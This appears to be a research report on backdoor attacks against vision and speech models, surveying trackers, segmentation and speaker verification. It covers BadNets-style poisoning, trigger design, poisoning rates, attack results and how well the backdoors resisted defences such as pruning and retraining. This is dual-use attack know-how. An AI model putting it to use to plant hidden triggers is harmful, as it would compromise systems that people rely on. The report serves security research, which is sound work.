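# Yiming Li's backdoor attacks on tracking, segmentation, speech and retrieval models

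## What is a backdoor attack, and what changes when a model does more than label images?

A backdoor attack tampers with the training of a machine-learning model so that the model works normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in its input. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it has a yellow square stuck on it. The attack is possible because most people who train models download data, rent computing time or start from a model that a stranger has posted online, and an outsider can interfere at any of these points.

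Most of the early research dealt with image classifiers, models that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Yiming Li, a machine-learning security researcher trained at Tsinghua University, and his co-authors extended the attack to models with other kinds of output, such as those that follow an object through a video or check whether a voice belongs to an account holder. Seeing how much of the original attack still works on these models helps show whether backdoors are a general weakness of trained models or mostly a problem with classifiers.

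### The BadNets recipe

Nearly all later attacks build on the method in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker starts from a training set of images *x* with correct labels *y* and picks a share γ of them (the poisoning rate) at random. The attacker puts the trigger on each chosen image, changes its label to a target label *y*ₜ, and mixes the altered images with the rest. Training then goes ahead as usual.

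Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, restate the stamping step as a formula:

G(x) = (1 − λ) ⊗ x + λ ⊗ t

Here *t* is an image that holds the trigger, λ is a mask the same size as the picture, and ⊗ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where λ is 0 the original pixel stays, and where λ is 1 the trigger's pixel replaces it. Values in between blend the two, a variant Xinyun Chen and colleagues proposed later in 2017. With λ = 0.2, a grey pixel of brightness 100 under a white trigger of brightness 255 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, so the trigger shows only faintly.

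Suppose the training set holds 10,000 pictures of road signs, each 32 pixels square, and γ is 1%. The trigger is a white square, three pixels by three, in the bottom right corner, so λ is 1 at nine positions and 0 at the other 1,015. The attacker draws 100 pictures, whitens those nine pixels in each, and relabels all 100 as "speed limit". The other 9,900 stay as they were. Whoever trains on this set adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the total error, or loss, as small as possible:

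min over θ of Σ L(f_θ(x), y)

The sum includes both altered and unaltered pictures. The shapes of the signs are enough to label the 9,900 unaltered pictures correctly. For most of the 100 altered ones, the shape suggests a different label from the one the attacker assigned, and the white square is the best clue to the attacker's label. A large network can learn to use both the shapes and the square.

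(Gu and colleagues actually added stamped copies and kept the originals, which would make 10,100 pictures here. The later restatement swaps them. And 1% is a convenient figure for arithmetic: in the original experiments on handwritten digits, the authors thought it worth pointing out that the attack still worked when altered images made up only 10% of the set.)

Gu and colleagues also looked inside their networks. In the digit classifier, they found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger. In the traffic-sign model, they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. These findings describe where the backdoor sits more than they explain why it forms. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), now a standard survey of the field, still lists the mechanism as an open problem.

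Two numbers measure an attack's success. Benign accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the backdoored model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. For example, if the trigger is added to 900 test signs that are not speed limits, and the model labels 880 of them "speed limit", the rate is 97.8%. An attacker needs both numbers to be high, because a model that does badly on ordinary inputs is unlikely to be deployed. For tasks without a single correct label, researchers replace accuracy with the task's usual score.

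The traffic-sign results show how hard it would be for a buyer to notice the backdoor. A model trained without it averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs. The model with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3%, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Testing on held-out pictures would not reveal this, since none of them has a square on it. The backdoored model also classified a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed limit, with 95% confidence. That result comes from one photograph of one sign, so it is much weaker evidence than the test-set figures.

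A sticker can also lower the accuracy of a benign model, one with no backdoor, by covering part of the sign. When Gu and colleagues tried to cause any wrong label, the benign model's accuracy fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on stickered ones, while the backdoored model's accuracy on stickered signs was 1.3%. The backdoor accounts for the difference between 82.0% and 1.3%. Any experiment that reports only the drop in accuracy after adding the trigger, without testing a benign model on the same inputs, will overstate the attack's effect.

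Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. A backdoored model for American signs had its final layers retrained on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on Swedish signs with stickers, while a model retrained from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker wants

In their survey, Li and colleagues sort attackers by what the victim has outsourced. If the victim only downloads data, the attacker can alter only that data. If the victim rents a training platform, a dishonest platform can change the data and the training schedule, but not the model structure the customer ordered. If the victim downloads a finished model, the attacker has controlled everything before the victim uses it.

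In a poison-only attack, the attacker can alter only the training data, while in a training-control attack the attacker also runs the training. Poison-only attacks are harder to carry out because the attacker has no say in how others train on the data, but they are more worrying because someone could attempt one just by posting a dataset online. The defender's options differ too. A victim who has the poisoned data can inspect it or train differently, but one who can only use a finished model through an online service can do little more than filter its inputs.

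BadNets falls between attacks that only poison the training data and attacks that also control training. Its attacker is an outside trainer who may do anything, including setting the model's parameters by hand. In practice, BadNets relied on altered data, plus a few changes to settings such as the batch size when training would not converge. Later researchers dropped the control over training and use BadNets as a poison-only attack.

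Attackers also have different goals. A targeted attack aims to make the model give one chosen wrong output, such as "speed limit", while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model fails in any way. The two are much alike for someone attacking a classifier, because even an untargeted attacker has to put some false label into the training set (Gu and colleagues picked one at random), but they differ more when the model is a tracker.

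The false labels are also the easiest thing to catch. Anyone who looks through the 100 altered pictures in the example will find stop signs labelled as speed limits. A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct, but the attack is weaker. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, give the usual explanation, which is that a picture of a real speed-limit sign already contains the features that justify its label, and these interfere with learning the trigger. Alexander Turner and colleagues, who tried the approach first, therefore distorted the pictures before adding the trigger, to make those features less useful.

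### Backdoors and adversarial attacks

People often confuse backdoor attacks with adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a trained model without having tampered with its training. The adversarial attacker usually queries the model many times to find a small change to one input that flips the answer, which is often too slow to do in real time. A backdoor attacker prepares the trigger before the model goes into service, and may then need only a sticker to use it.

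The contrast is less clear for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a normally trained model on many different images. Li and colleagues concede in the survey that these can look the same as a backdoor. One difference they offer is that a backdoor attacker knows the trigger in advance, while an adversarial attacker must compute the perturbation. This does not always hold, since they also describe a family of backdoor attacks with computed triggers, some of them made from universal perturbations. The more reliable difference is that a backdoor attacker creates the weakness, while an adversarial attacker exploits one left by normal training.

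The difference between backdoors and adversarial inputs matters in practice because fixing one problem may not fix the other. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to outlast any fix for adversarial inputs, reasoning that neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and act on them. The survey cites an experiment by Weng and colleagues in which training a model to resist adversarial inputs may have made it more vulnerable to backdoors.

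### When the output is not a label

Every part of the recipe except the stamping formula depends on *y*ₜ, a label from a fixed list. Even when BadNets attacked a traffic-sign detector, which draws boxes around signs as well as naming them, it changed only the names.

When a model's output isn't a single label from a fixed list, the attacker has to decide what form the wrong output should take. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so its output is a whole map. With only ten classes and a 100-by-100-pixel image, there are 10^10,000 possible maps, and most would look absurd. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, had to choose between replacing the entire map and relabelling one kind of object within it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, could target the bounding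 box so that the detector misses the object.

A tracker differs even more from an image classifier. It takes a video with an object marked in the first frame and returns a box around that object in each later frame. The object may belong to a class absent from its training data. An attacker most plausibly wants the tracker to lose the object, regardless of where the box ends up.

In speaker verification, the attacker has no target label to assign. The model turns each recording into a list of numbers. When a customer enrols, the system averages the lists from that customer's recordings and stores the result, and it later accepts a caller whose numbers are similar enough. The customer need not appear in the training data. In *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) therefore had to tie a trigger to a person about whom the attacker knows nothing. Image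 search systems similarly compare a query with a database, but they return a ranked list, so a wrong result is a bad list.

The trigger also has to suit the type of data. A white square can't be used in an audio file, and in a video the attacker must also choose which frames carry the trigger. How well it has to be hidden depends on which part of training the attacker can control. Someone who publishes poisoned data has to worry about people inspecting it. For the tracking attack, Li and colleagues assume the attacker has full control of training. They say an inconspicuous trigger then matters less than a tracker that performs well enough that people will download it.

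The label change used to attack image classifiers also works on some other tasks. For example, the speech-command models that Cai and colleagues attack classify sound by choosing one word from a list. The label change needs no modification there, so the new work is in designing the trigger.

### Li's part in this work

Yiming Li is a common name, and several researchers who bear it work in computing or engineering. The papers discussed here belong to the person in dblp's *Yiming Li 0004*, an entry in a bibliography of computer science that links him to Zhejiang University and, for his doctorate, to Tsinghua. (The entry dates the doctorate to 2013. That must be a slip, since he was still describing the dissertation as unfinished ten years later.)

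That description is a two-page summary for the AAAI conference, *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision* (Li, 2023). Li says there are six challenges but lists only five. The third is that almost all existing work dealt with image classification, while attacks on other important vision tasks were "left far behind". The others concern triggers in the physical world, attacks that defences catch too easily, beneficial uses of backdoors such as proving that someone trained on a protected dataset, and code too inconsistent for fair comparison. For the third challenge, he presents only the tracking attack. He reports that carrying over the existing classifier attacks did not work, so he and his co-authors built a new one. The summary does not mention segmentation, detection or speech.

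The survey is less consistent about other tasks. It says at one point that its framework "can be easily generalized" to tasks such as speech recognition, but leaves them out of scope. Later it says that tasks differ so much that the main design questions have completely different answers for each, and it calls for task-specific attacks. The second statement fits the later papers better. The framework scores an attack by whether the model's label for a triggered input equals a label computed from the true one. That covers speech commands directly and can be extended to a map of pixel labels, but it has no obvious meaning for a customer who was never in the training data. The survey's design questions for new tasks cover how to build the trigger, define stealth and get past defences, but not what the wrong output should be.

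The table lists the papers by date of publication, which in some cases is a year later than the preprint.

| Task | Paper | Year and venue | Li's place among the authors | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and video retrieval | *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* | 2020, ECCV | Third of seven, equal contribution with the first two | The query only; an adversarial attack, not a backdoor |
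| Speaker verification | *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* | 2021, ICASSP | Second of six, equal contribution with the first | Training data |
| Semantic segmentation | *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models* | 2021, ICLR workshop | First of five, equal contribution with the second | Training data |
| Object tracking | *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* | 2022, ICLR | First of five, equal contribution with the second | Training data and the training procedure |
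| Object detection | *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* | 2023, ICASSP | Second of four, corresponding author | Training data |
| Speech commands | *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* | 2024, IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security | Last of six | Training data |

This report includes the retrieval paper, *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020), because its subject makes it easy to mistake for a backdoor attack. Four of the five actual backdoor attacks need only the data; the exception is the attack on tracking, the task Li chose to represent the move beyond image classification. Li's share in the work varies a good deal. The first and corresponding authors of the speech-command paper, for example, are at Hohai University in Nanjing, so "Li's attacks" is at best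 a loose name for the group.

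## How can a trigger in one frame make a tracker lose its object?

Most trackers store the object they follow as a single picture from the first frame of the video, and the tracking attack exploits this. Li and colleagues aimed it at siamese trackers, the most popular design at the time, which are named for the network's two identical halves.

Suppose someone draws a box around a car in the first frame. The tracker crops the box and uses it as the template, which most trackers keep unchanged for the rest of the video. In each later frame, the tracker crops a larger patch, the search region, around the place where it last found the car. A network called the backbone turns both crops into features, the lists of numbers that the tracker compares. A classification branch uses these features to produce a score map, with one score for each candidate box in the search region, and a regression branch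 calculates the exact position and size of the box. The tracker outputs the best-scoring box for that frame and centres the next search region on it.

In the doctoral thesis *Towards Reliable Visual Object Tracking*, Cheng (2023) writes that Siamese trackers also often lower the scores near the edge of the search region, so that things around the object don't distract the tracker. But if the tracker has already drifted off the car, the car is now near the edge, and the lowered scores make it harder to find again.

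### Flipping labels in one branch

The obvious way to carry BadNets over is to attack the classification branch, because it is a classifier with only two labels. In training, a candidate box has the label +1 if it lies in the central area of the object and −1 if it doesn't. The attacker picks some training samples, adds the trigger and flips every sign, so that the object counts as background and the background as object. The loss on the altered samples is the average of

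L(G(x), z, b, −y) + L(x, G(z), b, −y)

where *x* is the search region, *z* the template, *b* the true box, *y* the labels, and G the stamping function from the BadNets recipe. The first term has the trigger in the search region and the second has it in the template. Training minimises this together with the usual loss on unaltered samples.

Li and colleagues call this the branch-oriented backdoor attack (BOBA) and use it as their baseline. Both terms use the true box *b*, so flipping the labels doesn't train the regression branch to predict a wrong box.

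### Pushing the features apart

Their own method, the few-shot backdoor attack (FSBA), has no false labels at all. It works on the features, before any branch uses them, through a quantity called the feature loss:

L_f(x, z) = d(φ(x), φ(G(x))) + d(φ(z), φ(G(z)))

Here φ is the backbone and *d* is the distance between two lists of numbers, calculated as the sum of their absolute differences. If a picture had the features (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) without the trigger and (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) with it, the distance would be 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.1. The feature loss adds the distances for the search region and the template, so it measures how much the trigger changes the features that the rest of the tracker receives.

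Training alternates between two steps. The first maximizes L_f on a random 10% of the training data, and the second minimizes the normal tracking loss on benign data. The first step uses a learning rate between a tenth and a half of the normal one, depending on the tracker.

The attack works if the triggered car no longer resembles the car in the template, or if a triggered template no longer resembles the car, so the attacker doesn't have to choose where the wrong box should go. The attack requires adding a new term to the training procedure, which makes it a training-control attack.

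"Few-shot" here refers to the number of video frames that carry the trigger when the attacker uses the backdoor, rather than the number of training examples, its usual meaning. In one-shot mode only the first frame carries the trigger, and in few-shot mode the first 10% of frames do. Videos in LaSOT, one of the test sets, average about 2,500 frames, so "few" can mean around 250 frames.

### What happened in the tests

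Li and colleagues tested three trackers: SiamFC, from 2016, and the newer SiamRPN++ and SiamFC++. The trigger was a black-and-white square covering 1% of the search area. They used the 100 videos of OTB100, 180 short videos from GOT10K and the 280 long videos of LaSOT.

The main score, AUC, measures how well the predicted box overlaps the true one. For each frame, the overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Plotting the fraction of frames that pass each overlap threshold gives a curve, and AUC is the area under that curve, given here as a percentage. The table gives the OTB100 results.

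| Tracker | Training | AUC, no trigger | AUC, trigger in first frame | AUC, trigger in first 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | Benign | 58.93 | 54.06 | 54.44 |
| | BOBA | 53.78 | 9.51 | 7.64 |
| | FSBA | 57.82 | 10.20 | 6.49 |
| SiamRPN++ | Benign | 63.18 | 61.64 | 62.15 |
| | BOBA | 54.85 | 21.02 | 15.84 |
| | FSBA | 55.72 | 12.75 | 6.79 |
| SiamFC++ | Benign | 64.13 | 59.79 | 61.51 |
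| | BOBA | 60.81 | 57.79 | 57.04 |
| | FSBA | 62.73 | 18.78 | 10.65 |

On SiamFC++ without the trigger, the FSBA model scores 62.73 and the benign model 64.13, a difference few users would notice. With the trigger in the first frame only, the FSBA model's score falls to 18.78. The benign model scores 59.79 on the same triggered videos, so the backdoor itself lowers the score by about 41 points. BOBA's backdoor lowers it by only 2 points, to 57.79.

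Li and colleagues describe BOBA as ineffective against both newer trackers, which is right for SiamFC++ but too strong for SiamRPN++, where BOBA cut AUC from 54.85 to 21.02. On the older SiamFC, BOBA roughly matched FSBA, although FSBA preserved more of the tracker's normal performance. Results on LaSOT were similar. With the trigger in the first frame, SiamFC++ scored 43.06 under BOBA and 16.39 under FSBA, while SiamRPN++ scored 10.86 and 7.39. The evidence that FSBA is needed therefore comes mostly from SiamFC++.

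When the attack succeeds, the tracker's box grows, shrinks or jumps to a different object. Sometimes the tracker follows the wrong object for a while and then returns to the right one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the true object happening to move back under the box.

### Why the feature loss helps

The paper's explanation starts with the number of branches in each tracker. SiamFC has only a classification branch, SiamRPN++ adds a regression branch, and SiamFC++ adds a third for "centerness", roughly how near a location is to the object's centre. BOBA directly targets only the classification branch, while FSBA changes the features that all the branches share.

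To check this, they measured how much the trigger changed the loss in each branch at the end of training. In the regression branch of SiamFC++, the difference was 0.0512 for the benign model, 0.0306 for BOBA and 0.5404 for FSBA, so BOBA left that branch no more sensitive to the trigger than normal training did. In the classification branch, the difference was 0.4303 for BOBA and 0.0195 for the benign model, but this was evidently not enough to make the tracker lose the object.

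The authors also argue that an attack works when triggered and benign frames are far apart in feature space. Feature plots show that BOBA separates them in SiamFC but not in the two newer trackers. But BOBA still did a lot of damage to SiamRPN++, one of those two, so separation seems to help an attack without being strictly necessary.

Another experiment varied the poisoning rate on SiamFC. The scores are precision, the share of frames where the centre of the predicted box is close to the true centre (within 20 pixels, in Cheng's definition).

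| Poisoning rate | Feature loss L_f | Precision, no trigger | Precision, trigger in first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 79.23 | 72.43 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 79.31 | 63.83 |
| 4% | 1.04 | 78.95 | 31.31 |
| 6% | 1.69 | 75.77 | 19.21 |
| 8% | 4.27 | 77.68 | 12.54 |
| 10% | 8.46 | 75.98 | 11.06 |

As the feature loss rises, precision on triggered videos falls, as the explanation predicts. Most of the drop comes early. Between 6% and 10%, the feature loss grows fivefold, but precision falls by only another 8 points. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden might prefer 4%, which barely affects performance on normal videos but still more than halves precision on triggered ones. The experiment's weakness is that it uses SiamFC, on which flipping labels works just as well, so the table doesn't show that the feature loss makes the difference on SiamFC++.

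A trigger in a single frame is enough because, as Li and colleagues point out, each search region depends on the tracker's previous output, so an error in one frame carries over into the next. The more the trigger disturbs one frame, the longer the effect should last.

There is also a simpler explanation. The tracker takes its template from the first frame and never updates it, so a trigger in that frame is part of every comparison until the video ends, even after the square has gone from view. Both attack modes put the trigger in the first frame, so the results can't show how much each effect contributes. A test with a clean template and a trigger in a later frame, such as the fiftieth, would have helped separate the two. The difference matters to a real attacker, who may need the sticker to be on the object when someone marks it for tracking.

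### How well the backdoor stays hidden

Without a trigger, the backdoored SiamFC++ still performs well, but the backdoored SiamRPN++ does not. The AUC of SiamRPN++ fell from 63.18 to 55.72 on OTB100, from 67.38 to 54.20 on GOT10K and from 48.79 to 38.36 on LaSOT. Anyone who compared the backdoored model with published scores for SiamRPN++ would probably download a different one.

The physical test is also limited. Li and colleagues printed the trigger, stuck it on an iPad and on a person, and filmed each with a smartphone. The backdoored SiamFC++ drew boxes much too small for both, and by the end of the iPad video it was following the wrong object. These results are encouraging for an attacker, but the test covered only two objects and reported no scores. The trigger was also on each object before filming started and presumably stayed in view, so the videos show that it still works after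 being printed and filmed, but provide little evidence about whether one frame is enough.

Li and his colleagues tested defences on SiamFC++ using OTB100 videos with the trigger in the first frame. Before any defence, precision was 84.01% without the trigger and 25.52% with it. Shifting the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of every frame never raised precision on triggered videos above 40%. Retraining the model for 20 epochs on benign samples, equal to 5% or 10% of the data, raised it further than the colour changes did. In every case, precision on triggered videos remained more than 40 points below precision on normal ones.

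Pruning removes the parts of a network that respond least to benign inputs, on the theory that they contain the backdoor. Removing 5% of the channels in the backbone's last layers left precision on triggered videos almost unchanged, at 26.70, which Li and colleagues count as resistance to pruning. But it also cut precision on normal videos from 84.01 to 51.04, making the tracker unusable, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether more careful pruning could remove the backdoor. Pruning did defeat the basic version of an attack that Cheng developed on siamese trackers, and he had to build a second version to withstand it.

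Mode connectivity repair trains a second model and searches a path between it and the original for a cleaner one. It preserved normal performance but did not improve tracking on triggered videos, where precision fell to 17.27 with 5% benign samples.

Li and colleagues left out defences that protect training against poisoned data, which is fair, since their attacker runs the training and would not use them. They also left out methods that detect whether a model has a backdoor, on the grounds that detection does not directly make the model more robust. This omission is harder to accept, because a customer who learns that a tracker has a backdoor can delete the tracker.

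Their ethics statement says that no effective defence had yet been developed, and recommends using trusted training resources to reduce or even avoid the threat. That is sound advice against this attack, which requires the attacker to train the model.

### Attacks that need only the data

In *BadTrack* (2023), Huang, Yu and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a tracker by altering only the training videos.

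The method relies on how trackers are trained, with patches that cover the object as positive examples and patches from the surrounding background as negative ones. Huang and colleagues put the trigger in the background, close enough to the object to fall inside the search region, and leave the box label correct. The training code then automatically labels the patches with the trigger as background, and the tracker learns to associate the trigger with background. To use the backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger on the object.

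This is a clean-label attack. The authors also tried a version with false labels, placing the trigger on the object and shifting the box away from it. Both versions altered 10% of the training frames.

On SiamRPN++, the false-label attack worked better, reducing AUC on triggered LaSOT videos to 7.24, compared with 19.51 for the clean-label version. On OSTrack, a newer transformer-based tracker, the clean-label attack reduced AUC from 68.85 to 17.49, while the false-label version had almost no effect. This is surprising because clean-label attacks on image classifiers are usually weaker. Huang and colleagues suggest that wrong labels have less effect on a transformer tracker because it learns from patches across the whole search region.

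They also compare the version with false labels to FSBA, but they do not appear to have run FSBA themselves, because their FSBA figures are identical to the few-shot results that Li and colleagues published. The two attacks also used triggers differently. FSBA had its trigger in the first 10% of frames, including the template, while BadTrack had a trigger of a different size in every frame except the template. The similar scores on triggered videos (5.61 for FSBA and 7.24 for BadTrack on LaSOT) therefore don't show which attack is stronger. The comparison on normal videos is more useful, because each attack can be compared with its own benign model. On GOT10K, FSBA lowered SiamRPN++'s overlap by about 13 points, and BadTrack lowered it by 2.

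In BadTrack's tests on OSTrack, putting the trigger in the first 1,000 frames after a clean template did much less harm than putting it in every frame. Once the trigger disappeared, the tracker usually found the object again if it was still in the search region. This suggests that the fixed template is more likely than carried errors to explain FSBA's one-frame result, but the evidence isn't conclusive because it comes from a different attack on a different tracker.

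No one seems to have tried FSBA on a transformer tracker. Huang and colleagues say it does not apply to designs like OSTrack, which process the template and search region together, because its feature loss needs the separate features of a siamese network. They base this on the design and do not test it.

Other backdoors do work on transformers. In Cheng's attack, TAT, the attacker controls training and teaches the tracker to follow the trigger. The thesis includes results for STARK, a transformer tracker, although Huang and colleagues describe TAT as tested only on siamese trackers. With the trigger in both the template and the search region, the backdoored STARK placed its box on the trigger in 99.8% of OTB100 frames, compared with 0.6% for a benign STARK. The backdoor is designed not to activate when the trigger is in the template alone, and in that case STARK's AUC for the real object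 was 62.0, close to its normal 64.0.

The BadTrack backdoor was less effective against DiMP, a tracker that takes in several frames and keeps adjusting itself during the video. It lowered DiMP's AUC only from 54.40 to 49.56. Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TSBA*, have since reported a poison-only attack that significantly degrades siamese trackers, transformer trackers and trackers that use information over time. They place triggers on both the object and the background, and optimise the trigger pattern.

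Attackers can now also steer a tracker by poisoning only its training data. In *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, Wei Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025) train the tracker to treat the trigger as the object, either by moving the box label onto the trigger or by laying the trigger over the real object. The attacker can then make the predicted box grow, shrink or follow a chosen path. With SiamFC++ and GOT10K, a clean-label version that poisoned whole videos lowered the paper's measure of box size to 0.73 at the strongest shrinking setting and raised it to 1.73 at the strongest expanding setting, compared with 1.05 to 1.07 for the benign tracker. The result tables cover only SiamFC++ and SiamRPN++, and include neither FSBA nor a transformer tracker.

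All these attacks target trackers that follow one object at a time. Li and colleagues had said that their formulation would extend easily to several objects, and *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking* (2026) reports a backdoor that lets an object with the trigger escape this kind of tracking. It works on systems that detect objects first and then link them from frame to frame, and on systems that do both together.

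## What is the wrong answer when the output is a map, a set of boxes or a chain of reasoning?

An attacker who poisons a segmentation model's training data has to assign a false label to every pixel they want the model to get wrong, whereas someone attacking a tracker does not have to choose the wrong output. Li and colleagues tried two ways of assigning those labels in their 2021 workshop paper on segmentation.

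The image-level attack applies BadNets to segmentation unchanged. The attacker puts the trigger on many different pictures and gives all of them the same false map. Li and colleagues used the map of a randomly chosen road scene, so a triggered photograph of a kitchen should produce the map of that road, which anyone looking at the output would notice.

The fine-grained attack keeps each picture's own map and relabels only the classes the attacker chooses. An attack matrix A, with a row and a column for each of the K classes, lists the changes. A_ij = 1 means that pixels of true class *i* get the label *j*, and each row contains exactly one 1. With four classes, the matrix for turning people into palms is:

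| True class | road | person | wall | palm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| wall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| palm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To relabel a pixel, the attacker finds the row for its true class and assigns the class whose column holds the 1. In what Li and colleagues call a 1-to-1 attack, the pixels (road, person, person, wall) become (road, palm, palm, wall). In their N-to-1 attack, every row has its 1 in the "wall" column, so the same four pixels become (wall, wall, wall, wall).

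### A drawn line or an object in the scene

The paper uses two kinds of trigger. One is a black line, eight pixels wide, drawn on the picture. The other is an object already in the scene: grass for the image-level attack and a wall for the fine-grained ones. With a scene object, the attacker changes only the labels. Li and colleagues expected this to work less well because such a trigger is harder for a network to memorise.

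They trained three models (DeepLabv3, DenseASPP and DANet) on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes. They poisoned about 10% of the pictures for the image-level and N-to-1 attacks and nearly 20% for the 1-to-1 attack. The table gives the range across the three models. Its last column uses mIOU, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions for each class, averaged over the classes.

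| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate (%) | Same measure, benign model (%) | Change in mIOU on normal pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-level | Line | 96.9–98.8 | 8.9–9.1 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Image-level | Grass | 63.3–70.2 | 13.0–13.5 | −2.0 to −1.8 |
| N-to-1 | Line | 99.2–99.8 | 14.8–16.8 | −0.7 to −0.4 |
| N-to-1 | Wall | 50.9–71.6 | 14.8–16.8 | −3.4 to −3.2 |
| 1-to-1 | Line | 77.9–83.2 | 0 | 0 to +0.9 |
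| 1-to-1 | Wall | 71.9–76.1 | 0 | −0.6 to −0.1 |

The line works almost perfectly when the false answer is simple. The 1-to-1 attack is harder because the model must still find the people before it can mislabel them, and it succeeds less often even with twice as much poisoned data. However, it doesn't affect how the model labels the rest of the picture. Across all pixels in pictures with the line, 74.2% to 76.8% got the label the attacker wanted, about the same as the models' accuracy on normal pictures.

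The results with scene objects are mixed, although the paper's summary describes the attacks as successful whatever the trigger. In the worst case, the N-to-1 attack with a wall as the trigger made the model label only 50.9% of pixels as "wall". A benign model already labels about 15% that way, probably because that share of the pixels really is wall. On normal pictures, the same attack also lowered mIOU by more than 3 points and pixel accuracy by 6 to 7 points.

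Another drawback of a scene object, for the attacker, is that ordinary pictures can activate the backdoor. Li and colleagues poisoned every training picture that contained both a wall and a person, apparently nearly a fifth of the set. If users' pictures are similar, the model will label people as palms in about one in five of them with no attacker involved. The mIOU score would barely change, because it averages over 150 classes, and even a fall from 75% to zero in one class would lower it by only half a point. A user who looked at the score for "person" alone would see the problem at once.

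### Later attacks on segmentation

*Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) also relabels one class, changing the label of cars to road in Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. Its trigger is a small Hello Kitty picture that can appear anywhere except on a car. A trigger on a nearby wall can affect how the model labels the car because segmentation models use each pixel's surroundings to classify it.

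They strengthened the basic attack in two ways. One puts the trigger as close as possible to the cars in the training pictures. The other gives 50,000 randomly chosen pixels in each poisoned picture the labels of other classes in that picture, which pushes the model to use a wider area of the picture. With 5% of the data poisoned and the trigger close to the car at test time, the basic attack succeeded on 62% of car pixels, the close-trigger version on 82% and the random-label version on 92%. When the trigger was 120 to 150 pixels away, the figures were 55%, 46% and 91%. So training with close triggers makes the attack weaker than the basic one if the attacker can't get the trigger near the car later.

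Lan and colleagues also printed the trigger and filmed it outdoors. In 265 video frames, the three versions succeeded on 60% to 64% of car pixels. This is better evidence than the physical test of the tracking attack, which has no reported scores. Lan and colleagues contrast their work with Li's "digital" attack, in which a line always sits at the top of the picture. The contrast is accurate for the line, but it leaves out the walls and grass, which need no digital editing.

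In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested the scene-object version. They use the same abbreviation as Li's paper, FGBA, which stands for "fine-grained backdoor attack", but wrongly expand it as "Feature-space Gradient-based Backdoor Attack". They judge the attack too weak and quote a success rate of 73.7%, but this is near the bottom of their own results, which range from 71% to 96% across 18 combinations of model and dataset.

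ConSeg attributes the weakness to a mismatch between the relabelled object and its surroundings. A patch of "road" in the shape of a cyclist contradicts what the model has learned about where roads occur. ConSeg therefore scatters a few labels that often appear near roads, such as "sidewalk" and "car", inside the relabelled region. Four pixels for each of five classes are enough. The trigger is a real object, such as a motorcycle, cut out of one photograph and pasted into another. ConSeg succeeded on 94% to nearly 100% of pixels, on average about 14 percentage points more than Li's attack.

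The black line did much worse when Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested it again in *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), succeeding on 18% of pixels, compared with 83% for the Influencer attack. But their line may not have been the same as Li's, which makes the result hard to interpret. They report a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.74 decibels for the line, meaning that it changed the picture by an average squared amount of about 8% of the largest possible. An eight-pixel line could do that only in a picture less than about 95 pixels tall, even if it covered pure white.

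Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier attacks for only turning objects into background. Li's matrix can express any relabelling of classes, so this is a limit of what people had tested more than of the method. Their attack, BadSeg, optimises the trigger on a substitute model and favours pairs of classes with similar features. It succeeded on 91% to 98% of pixels in its main tests, but results varied greatly with the victim class. Cars became road 94% of the time, riders 41% and trains 1%. They attribute the failure on trains to how few there are in the data.

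The results also depend on the dataset. In *RePAIR*, Brosch and Maag (2026) tried five newer attacks on ADE20K, the dataset Li had used, and none succeeded on more than 5% of pixels. They poisoned 10% of the pictures and tried to turn cars into road, whereas Li's 1-to-1 attack poisoned nearly 20% and turned people into palms. Those differences might explain the gap, but none of these three re-tests ran Li's own attack on ADE20K, so his figures for that dataset are still supported by only one short paper.

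### Do 22,500 class pairs stop a defender?

Li and colleagues argued that their attacks would naturally resist defences that reconstruct the trigger. On a classifier, such a defence takes each label in turn and searches for a small pattern that pushes any input towards that label. They wrote that in segmentation the defender would have to cover every pair of true and false classes, which means K² searches for K classes, or 22,500 for 150 classes. For the image-level attack, the number of possible false maps is K raised to the number of pixels. They called this amount of computation "unbearable", but ran no defence and left the question to future work.

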